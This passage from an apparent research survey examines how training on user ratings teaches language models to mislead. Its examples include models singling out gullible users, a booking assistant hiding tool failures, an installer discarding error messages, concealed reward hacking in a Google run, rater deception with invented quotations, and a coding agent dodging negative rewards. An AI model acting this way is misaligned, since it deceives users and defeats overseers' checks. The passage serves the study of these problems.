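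Standard tests are even less likely to detect it, because their questions don't include notes about a gullible user. Williams and colleagues ran their models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its quiz answers to suit the user's opinion, and the second checks whether it gives kinder feedback on work the user likes. Lower scores are better.

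| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Trained on booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Trained on therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Trained on therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained on therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that had learned to lie about bookings scored exactly the same as the original, and the one that targeted 2 per cent of its users scored slightly better.

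The model learned to distinguish gameable users even without notes describing them as gullible. In further tests, half of the users were gameable. When the only other difference was that these users liked red and the rest liked blue, the model learned to use the colour as its cue, and did so faster than with the notes on gullibility. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had only their replies to go by and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

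Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them. Products with a memory give the model much more information about their users. OpenAI reported that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried to remove the harm while still training on user ratings, by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round. Even when these examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, the model went on encouraging harmful habits in the therapy setting. But its scores on the public tests improved, as the last row of the table shows, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the model was safer than before its training on ratings.

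The researchers also had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before they entered the training data. They tried four versions of this: a plain instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every case, and combining their strengths did not produce a better filter.

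In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through. In the other two settings, the judge missed much of the subtler manipulation.

The most worrying result came from the booking task. The vetoes stopped the model from claiming false success, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. It agreed with the person who wanted the festival pass that subtitles can be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. The researchers had told the judge that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error counted as deception. These instructions didn't help much, because each piece of advice sounded reasonable.

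This is arguably worse for the developer than the lie. A user with a false confirmation will find out when the ticket doesn't arrive, but a user who decides to stay at home never learns that the booking system was down. The filter therefore replaced an error that people would eventually discover with one that goes unobserved.

An AI judge can also help detect such behaviour after training, at least when it is blatant. But the judge needs to be given conversations like those in which the model learned the behaviour. Usually only the developer has these, so outsiders have difficulty checking for it.

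### How real people rate

No real person gave a rating in any of these experiments, which is an obvious objection to them. In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) accept that some features are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that consistently lead to good ratings. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and that measuring how common it is would require experiments in real use. Repeatedly releasing such models to the public would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also argue that manipulation can emerge even if only a small minority of users behave like the simulated ones, since 2 per cent was enough in their experiments.

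The last argument is good but incomplete. The simulated gameable users rewarded the same behaviour every time, and the assistant could usually identify them from a short description. Real people are less consistent, which makes the pattern weaker and harder to learn. However, the effect also appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

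More recent evidence from real products shows that ratings are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied developers using a coding assistant called Cider Chat. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 responses, or 0.6 per cent of turns, and did so in about 2 per cent of conversations. Han and colleagues likewise call the heart reactions they used at Meta "inherently sparse".

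When so few people rate, who they are matters a great deal, but much less evidence has been published on that. If 2 per cent of users are gameable and they rate ten times as often as everyone else, they supply about 17 per cent of the ratings, but if they rarely rate, the model has much less chance of learning to exploit them. The simulation could not settle which is the case, because it scored every conversation and then selected the best and worst.

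*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on when people rate. It describes 15 versions of a model that Meta built for chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained smaller models to predict signals such as a thumbs-up, and found several biases. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor favoured flattery.

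The bias against clarifying questions would be dangerous in symptom advice. An answer may be safe only if the model first asks whether the patient can still lie flat or has vomited, and a model trained on thumbs-up ratings would learn to answer without asking.

Nie and colleagues also found that the predictors' scores depended on how satisfied the user already seemed, not on the quality of the latest reply. The balance of positive and negative ratings varied by activity, so a predictor could be accurate by detecting, for example, a romantic role-play without assessing its quality. The researchers concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators and used the predictors only as an additional score when choosing which sample answers to train on.

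Meta's twelfth version was optimized too far against a reward model. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's answers higher 70.7 per cent of the time, while one trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. In a seven-day test with real users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta could detect this failure because its goal was engagement, which it could measure directly. A developer of a medical assistant has no comparable daily measure of whether reassured users were well.

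People also give feedback by complaining or saying thanks in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined such replies in two large collections of real chats and describes them in its subtitle as "noisy as a learning signal". Negative feedback was frequent in later messages, while positive feedback was rare. In both collections, the user messages whose answers drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than a random sample. This may be because some users are pleased when a chatbot goes along with a request it should have resisted.

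None of this evidence shows a commercial assistant singling out vulnerable users as the simulated one did. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because companion chatbots may also attract more vulnerable people. The real-world evidence supports the simpler claim that ratings reward how a conversation feels when it ends.

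In the invented example of 10,000 consultations, the assistant reassured 9,000 people, 200 of whom were seriously ill. If 2 per cent of the 9,000 rate the conversation, the same share as for the coding assistant, the developer receives 180 ratings. About four of these come from people whose illness the assistant missed. They have just been told that they are fine, so they will probably press thumbs-up.

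## An installer that hides its error messages: what feedback can and cannot determine

People who rate an AI system often see only part of its work. A ChatGPT user can rate an answer without seeing the web pages it drew on, and a programmer may skim a log of thousands of lines. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this partial observability in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, and work out mathematically what training rewards when raters judge from a partial view. In their model, raters evaluate every run of the system, but their ratings measure how the run looked to the rater.

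### The installer and its log

Their main example is an AI agent that sets up a computer. It installs a graphics driver and then has to decide what to do about CUDA, a package that needs the driver and whose installation sometimes fails. The rater sees only a log of the messages that the agent's commands produce. The agent has three options:

- It can stop after the driver, so that the log contains nothing about CUDA.
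- It can install CUDA with normal logging, which records success or failure.
- It can install CUDA with "2>/dev/null" added to the command, which discards error messages. A success still appears in the log, but a failure leaves nothing, exactly as if the agent had stopped.

The rater's true values are 1 point for the driver, 10 for working CUDA and −5 for a failed installation. Hiding a failure subtracts a further h points, because the rater would rather know about it.

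Let s stand for everything that happened in a run and o for the log that the rater sees. The true return, G(s), is the run's total points. The rater's belief, B(s | o), is the probability that the rater gives to s after seeing o. The apparent return is what the run seems to be worth, averaged over all the runs s′ that the rater thinks possible:

G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Suppose that h is 1 and that the log shows a successful driver installation and then nothing. If the agent stopped there, the run is worth 1 point. If it hid a failure, the run is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A rater who thinks these explanations equally likely values the log at −2, which is 3 points too high if the agent hid a failure and 3 points too low if it stopped.

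Lang and colleagues call these gaps the overestimation error, E⁺, and the underestimation error, E⁻:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three policies have these averages:

| After installing the driver, the agent | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
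|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Normal logging is the best policy, but discarding errors looks best.

### Why training maximises the apparent return

Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose between two logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones. The developer fits a reward model to these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model reproduces the rater's choice frequencies exactly. Each frequency corresponds to only one difference in score, so the learned scores must equal the apparent return, G_obs, plus a constant that doesn't affect training. Training on these scores pushes the agent towards the policy with the highest average apparent return, which in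 the table is the one that discards errors.

This argument holds only if the same run always produces the same log. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Two ways to go wrong

Write J for a policy's average true return and J_obs for its average apparent return. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

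- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the rater overrates it more.
- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J. The agent gives up real value and the rater underrates it less.

They prove that if the policy that maximises J does not also maximise J_obs, then a policy trained to maximise J_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

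The reason takes only a few lines. Since G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻ for every run, the averages satisfy

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher on average, so it has more overestimation (E⁺), less underestimation (E⁻), or both. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is called overjustification.

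The word "deceptive" here means that training has favoured behaviour that people overrate, and does not imply that the agent intends anything. In the CUDA example, average overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5 when the agent switches from normal logging to discarding errors.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because informing people is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends his entire weekly hour with his supervisor proving how much work he did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

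The technical example is an agent that installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. Normal logging now records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same silent log as no attempt. The agent can switch on verbose logging to prove that it succeeded, but the rater dislikes long logs. Suppose installing NumPy earns 5 points, a failure loses 1 point, a long log loses 1 point, and the installation works half the time. Quiet installation then adds 2 points on average, and verbose installation adds 1.5. If the rater assumes a silent log means the agent did nothing, quiet successes get no credit, and training favours verbose installation.

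### How much suspicion helps

Whether training teaches the CUDA agent to hide failures depends on how suspicious the rater is. Let q be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure when the log contains nothing about CUDA. A visible failure costs 5 points in the rater's eyes, while a silent one costs q(5 + h). When CUDA is worth attempting, hiding therefore pays if

q < 5 / (5 + h)

When h is 1, the rater must be more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure before feedback favours normal logging. When h is 10, just over 33 per cent is enough. The more raters dislike concealment, the less suspicion they need to prevent it.

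But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after installing the driver, because stopping has a true return of 1, while trying to install CUDA with normal logging averages −2.5. But a rater who is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4. Since this is below −2.5, training teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, which is a case of overjustification.

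If the rater is less suspicious, training teaches the agent to try the installation and hide the failure. When the chance that CUDA works is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads training to the right choice. An agent that discards errors always looks better than one that never tries, because its log is the same if the installation fails and better if it works.

The NumPy agent's training also depends on how much the rater trusts silence. With the numbers above, if the rater thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that silence means a successful installation, training teaches the agent to skip installing NumPy and still get credit. Below 30 per cent, training favours verbose logging. It never favours installing quietly, because skipping the job produces the same silence without the risk of a visible error.

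Skipping NumPy counts as both faults under the formal definitions, because the rater overrates the silent log and there are no longer any quiet successes to underrate. The label "overjustification" fits badly, since the agent justifies nothing. The theorem is correct, but its categories do not always match the ordinary meaning of their names.

Lang and colleagues tested these predictions by training agents on the choices of a simulated rater, while varying the rater's beliefs and the penalties. The CUDA agent switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy agent matched the theory in all but four of the cases tested. In those four, it used verbose logging when the theory predicted that it would skip the installation.

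All this assumes that the rater's beliefs do not adjust to the agent's behaviour. Once the CUDA agent discards errors every time, a silent log always means a hidden failure. A rater who realised this would raise q to 1, value the policy at its true 3.0 and prefer normal logging. Lang and colleagues show that if raters knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent return would equal the average true return, but they consider this unrealistic. To correct their beliefs, raters would have to find out whether some of the silent logs hid failures, which the agent prevents by discarding the errors.

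### What unlimited comparisons leave open

The problem arises partly because the developer treats the rater as having seen everything. If the developer instead knew exactly what the rater believes after seeing each log, unlimited comparisons would reveal the apparent return of every log, again up to a constant. The developer could then try to work backwards to the true returns.

This works only if the logs contain enough information. A success with normal logging and a success with errors discarded leave the same CUDA log, and the rater values each at 10 points. If the rater thinks them equally likely, the choices determine only the average of the two values, which is 10. Values of 0 and 20 would produce the same choices, as would 9.4 and 10.6. Even the small error in the second pair is enough to mislead the agent. If a normal success is scored at 9.4 and one with errors discarded at 10.6,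 the policy that hides failures scores 3.3 in the example above and the other scores 3.2, so training again favours hiding failures.

A developer could add the assumption that a working copy of CUDA is worth the same however the agent installed it. This assumption is sensible, but it rests on the developer's judgement because no number of ratings can confirm it.

The general result describes which mistakes the ratings can never expose. Let B be the operation that turns true returns into the rater's expected return for each log, and let Γ be the operation that adds up the points for each state of the computer to give a run's return. Suppose someone changes the true returns by an amount G′. The rater's choices stay the same if B turns G′ into zero for every log. The change must also be possible, meaning that some assignment of points to states would produce it. Lang and colleagues call the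 set of such changes the ambiguity:

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

Here ker B contains everything that B turns into zero, and im Γ contains every return function that can be produced by assigning points to states. They prove that comparisons determine the true returns, up to a constant, if and only if the ambiguity contains only zero.

The same limit applies to false reassurance. In an invented example, a rater reads a calm answer about a symptom and thinks the patient is 98 per cent likely to be well. A correct reassurance is worth 1 point and a missed illness −50, so the rater values the answer at 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02. But the ratings would be the same if both outcomes were worth −0.02. A developer with only ratings of such answers could not tell whether a missed illness matters fifty times as much as a correct reassurance or just as much.

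Sometimes feedback on other logs provides the missing information. A silent log is ambiguous in the NumPy example too, but the rater also compares logs that have only one explanation, and the developer can learn from those comparisons what Python alone is worth. If the rater puts a 10 per cent chance on a quiet success, they value a silent log 0.5 points above Python alone, and dividing by 0.1 gives NumPy's true value of 5.

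The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, as it does when estimating missed cases from complaints. If the developer puts the rater's belief at 9 per cent, the result is 5.6, but at 2 per cent it is 25. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns. How small the errors in the belief must be depends on the case. If the rater almost never credits the agent with a quiet success, even a slight error can change the result a lot.

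### A small test of modelling the rater

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that accounted for the rater's beliefs. Their reward model had one value for each state of the computer. They trained it on all 28 pairs of possible runs, using the exact choice probabilities of a simulated rater, and set the penalties for hidden failures and long logs at 1. They then calculated the best policy for the learned values. All ten training runs in each setting gave the same policy.

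| Task and chance of success | What the rater thinks silence means | Ordinary training | Rater's beliefs modelled | Truly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Hidden failure, 50% likely | Discards errors | Discards errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% | Hidden failure, 90% likely | Normal logging | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 90% likely | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
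| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 10% likely | Verbose logging | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Modelling the rater's beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four settings, while ordinary training produced it in none. The failure in the first row comes from the ambiguity about successful CUDA installations. The reward model fitted the rater's choices, but its learned values still favoured discarding errors.

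The second row has the same ambiguity, but the agent still learned to stop. Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck, so their theory explains only the two NumPy successes, where the ratings contain enough information to determine the true returns.

The experiment involved no people and no language model, and the simulated rater's beliefs were known exactly. Even with that knowledge, the method can produce a worse policy than simply maximising how good the behaviour looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which this happens with some return functions that fit the ratings perfectly.

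### From toy logs to real raters

No real rater assigns an exact probability to every possible state of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them, such as whether the software works. These beliefs also vary from person to person, so a developer would need to learn them from data. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves.

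Lang and colleagues also simplify how people choose by assuming that raters work out an expected value and then make random errors around it. They call this assumption optimistic because real raters are likely to cause problems at least as bad. That seems reasonable for haste and inattention, but real raters may also do things the simulated ones cannot, such as asking to see the full log.

Another simplification, which matters more for AI assistants, is that the agent in the theory cannot simply claim that CUDA is working, because what the rater sees depends on what happened to the computer. The simulated booking assistant could simply claim success, and its users believed it. A user seeking medical advice often has little to go on besides the assistant's answer. Lang and colleagues leave this problem out, so their results probably understate how far apparent and true returns can diverge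 in conversation.

The agent in the installer example always knows the full state of the computer, but a symptom assistant does not know which users are ill, so it cannot selectively hide the cases it got wrong. Training on ratings can still make it more reassuring to all users.

Besides modelling beliefs, Lang and colleagues propose two ways to give raters more information. Developers could combine many cheap ratings of partial logs with fewer, more expensive ratings by people who see everything. In the CUDA example, a rater who saw the commands could judge the two kinds of success separately, which would remove the ambiguity that the belief model could not resolve. Alternatively, raters could question the model about what they did not see. That requires a reliable way to extract what the model has learned about its situation, and nobody has found one yet.

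### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google reported a case from actual training that resembles the CUDA example. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Dragan also co-wrote *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

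The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training. But the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common.

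The fall of 61 per cent makes the change look larger than it was. If hacks rose by 26 per cent, as their signs did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen by 10 per cent, from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had become much rarer.

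This parallels the installer closely in one respect, because a model that doesn't mention a hack is like an installer that discards an error message. A penalty that depends only on what the model writes works like a rater with no suspicion (q = 0). The model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the hack or by not mentioning it, and the second option keeps whatever reward the hack earns.

However, the penalty did not come from human feedback. No rater compared two runs or formed a belief about what had happened out of view, so the incident does not test the theorem or show how often people's ratings have this effect. It was also a single small run that was not part of any production model.

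In a similar Google run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less. The quoted passage does not say how much signs of hacking changed in that run, so we cannot tell from it whether the penalty also caused the 26 per cent rise in those signs.

Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It could count the hacks that the reasoning did not mention only because it could recognise them from the solutions alone.

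## Raters who judge before the outcome is known

The rater in the installer example judges from an incomplete log. Other raters can see everything but have too little time to check it, and many judge an answer before anything has happened that could show whether it was right.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied raters who were short of time on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

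The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The readers had the text and three minutes per answer. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each one.

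For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This is close to how the raters worked, since in a pilot the raters wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

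| Task and source of the training scores | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in approval comes from how the model presented its mistakes.

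Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, and raters noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence looked more convincing. In an answer about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests.

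The raters did not put less effort into judging the trained model's output. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. A detector that uses a model's internal activity did little better than chance on these programs, although it is almost perfect at spotting a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

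### Accepted mistakes become training data

When a rater accepts a wrong answer, the preference data records it as a good one, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to whatever made the answer convincing.

Suppose that raters accept 80 per cent of correct answers and that each acceptance earns the model one point. If they also accept 41 per cent of wrong answers, a correct answer earns 0.39 points more on average than a wrong one. If they accept 65 per cent of wrong answers, the difference falls to 0.15 points. A model that cannot work out the right answer can still gain 0.24 points on average if it argues for wrong answers well enough to raise their acceptance rate from 41 to 65 per cent.

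In the first row of the table, raters were wrong more than half the time. A developer who trained the next reward model on those verdicts would be giving it more false labels than true ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of an imitation of raters. Accuracy rose, and raters accepted far fewer additional mistakes. The reading model's arguments were often so unconvincing that raters chose "not sure". These results suggest that the training scores, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

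### A story cut to 482 tokens

Researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. During training, the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length, so for most questions the model lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

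The critics repeated one of the reading experiments with the full story and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy now rose with the training score. When they shortened the story but kept the newer model, accuracy was lower but did not fall during training as it had in the original experiment, so shortening the story was probably not the only cause of the original decline. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The original team replied that real raters cannot check long texts either, and that many developers shorten texts in training.

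The critics, including Carroll, who also worked on the simulated booking assistant, accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They rightly object to treating this experiment as a measure of what standard training does. But real people saw the full text and accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The missing story also makes the experiment resemble symptom advice, where neither the assistant nor its rater can look up whether the illness was serious.

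### Predicting an outcome and judging one

Extra time does not help a rater if the outcome has not happened yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In this method, a rater sees a simulated outcome before judging.

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, preferably the cheapest. The chatbot can see a table of features that the customer cannot. Set A has 8K and costs $1,860, set C has 8K and costs $1,438, and set B costs $1,010 with no resolution listed. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it, while one trained with hindsight recommended C.

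A rating given straight after the chat is partly a prediction of how the purchase will turn out. Let w be one way things could be (B has 8K, or it doesn't) and U(w) what the purchase is worth in that case. Liang and colleagues distinguish two values, which in simplified form are:

foresight value = sum over w of b(w) × U(w)

hindsight value = sum over w of P(w) × U(w)

Here b(w) is the customer's probability for w after the chat, and P(w) is the simulator's. Suppose a set with 8K is worth 1 and a set without it is worth −1. If the chatbot's claim leaves the customer 95 per cent sure that B has 8K, the foresight value of buying B is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the simulator's probability that B has 8K is 20 per cent, the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60.

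The chatbot can raise b(w) by sounding certain, but it cannot change P(w) as long as the simulator never sees the conversation. It still influences what the customer buys, so the way to earn a better rating is to recommend a set that really has 8K.

Here the rater may have seen the whole conversation, but the television has not arrived yet. In the installer problem, by contrast, the failure has already happened and the log doesn't show it.

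The theoretical result concerns how long the rater follows events. Suppose the rater sees N steps of what happens after the advice, each step is worth between r_min and r_max, and each counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. Then the difference in value that the rater sees between two pieces of advice is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and each step worth between −1 and 1, the limit is 18 points with no follow-up, 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. With enough follow-up, a rater who chooses by a formula like Bradley and Terry's will therefore choose almost as if the whole future were known. But the limit covers only events after the follow-up stops, and it holds only if the events shown to the rater are the right ones.

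### The shopping results

To produce training data, Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, chose what to buy, and then picked the preferred shop, either immediately or after being shown whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons.

They scored the result by true utility, which is −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Buying the cheapest suitable option scores 1, and buying any other suitable option scores less. The table gives results for a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

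| Who simulated the outcome | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (immediate rating) | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average true utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71 per cent of them bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Similarly, when chatbots recommended restaurants or online courses, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell.

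The researchers then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people, who each went through one of ten shopping scenarios. Straight after the chat, people gave nearly the same average rating to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (3.74 out of 5) and the one trained with hindsight (3.69). Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. The first chatbot's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Buyers wanted to return 64 per cent of the first chatbot's products and 23 per cent of the second's.

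People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly told someone that no set had 8K, that person left the shop and never found out. Even the true utility score misses this mistake, because it is 0 for everyone who buys nothing, whether or not the shop had what they wanted.

Simulation could in principle fill this gap, because a simulator can produce an outcome for any decision, including one the customer did not make. A developer could then show a customer who left what would have happened if they had stayed.

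### When the simulator makes the same mistake

For symptom advice, the simulator would have to predict whether the reassured patient was ill, and it might make the same mistake as the assistant. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors do not depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions. They also cite a test in which the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes (last row of their table). Its simulations were less accurate, but true utility still rose above zero. They expect the method to improve as models get better at prediction.

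This works well against exaggeration, but it does not help with ignorance. Suppose the same model serves as assistant and simulator, and it assigns a 99 per cent chance that a certain kind of chest pain is harmless when the true figure is 80 per cent. As before, a correct reassurance scores 1 point and a missed illness scores −50. Reassurance is then worth an average of 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 in the simulation and 0.80 − 10 = −9.2 in reality. Raters would see 99 healthy patients for every ill one and approve of the reassurance. They might even be more confident than raters with no simulation, because they would believe they knew the outcome.

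The shopping experiments do not test this case. The chatbot could read the true features in its table, so training on immediate ratings taught it to misstate facts it had. An assistant asked about a stranger's chest pain has no such table. A simulator built on different data, such as hospital records, would help to the extent that its mistakes differ from the assistant's.

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people. Its preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its purchasing decisions matched 95 per cent of the time. The check covered few scenarios and tested only how customers behave. It did not test whether the simulator can predict an outcome that nobody has recorded. The limitations they list concern long chains of events and differences between users, and do not include a blind spot that the simulator shares with the assistant.

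### Waiting for real outcomes

A developer could instead wait until the outcome is known. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting people's judgements over time rather than only once, during the conversation.

Asking raters to think ahead is easier, but their answer is still a prediction. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies both by what the person asking would most want to hear at that moment and by what would help most in the longer run. The paper describes the second ranking as a judgement, not an observed outcome.

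Developers could also ask users later what they did. Earlier research cited in *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people report following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but this doesn't show whether the advice was right. Han and colleagues, who trained models on heart reactions at Meta, suggest optimising in future for long-term satisfaction, measured by retention, engagement and trust, though a patient with an undiscovered illness could score highly on all three.

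Outcomes are easier to collect for computer code. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it trains its coding agent, Composer, on data from real use. Among other things, it measures whether the agent's edits stay in the user's code. In a live comparison, edits persisted 2.28 per cent more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Each training cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback is unlikely to include faults that appear months later.

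The agent also learned to avoid bad outcomes without doing better work. According to a summary of the post on the developer news site daily.dev, it produced broken tool calls to escape negative rewards and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. If the agent makes no edit, the user has nothing to undo. The outcome signal therefore covers only the cases in which the agent acted, just as a bank's repayment records cover only the loans it made. The company could see these behaviors in its logs, but a symptom assistant that avoided bad outcomes by sending fewer people for tests would be harder to spot.

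### Giving raters an AI assistant

Developers can also help raters find mistakes before the outcome is known. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 factual sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 80.6 per cent of the time. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the checker 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

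The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people judge the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Only search results with selected quotations worked well. They raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent unassisted). Raters still misjudged more than a third of the sentences that the AI had got wrong.

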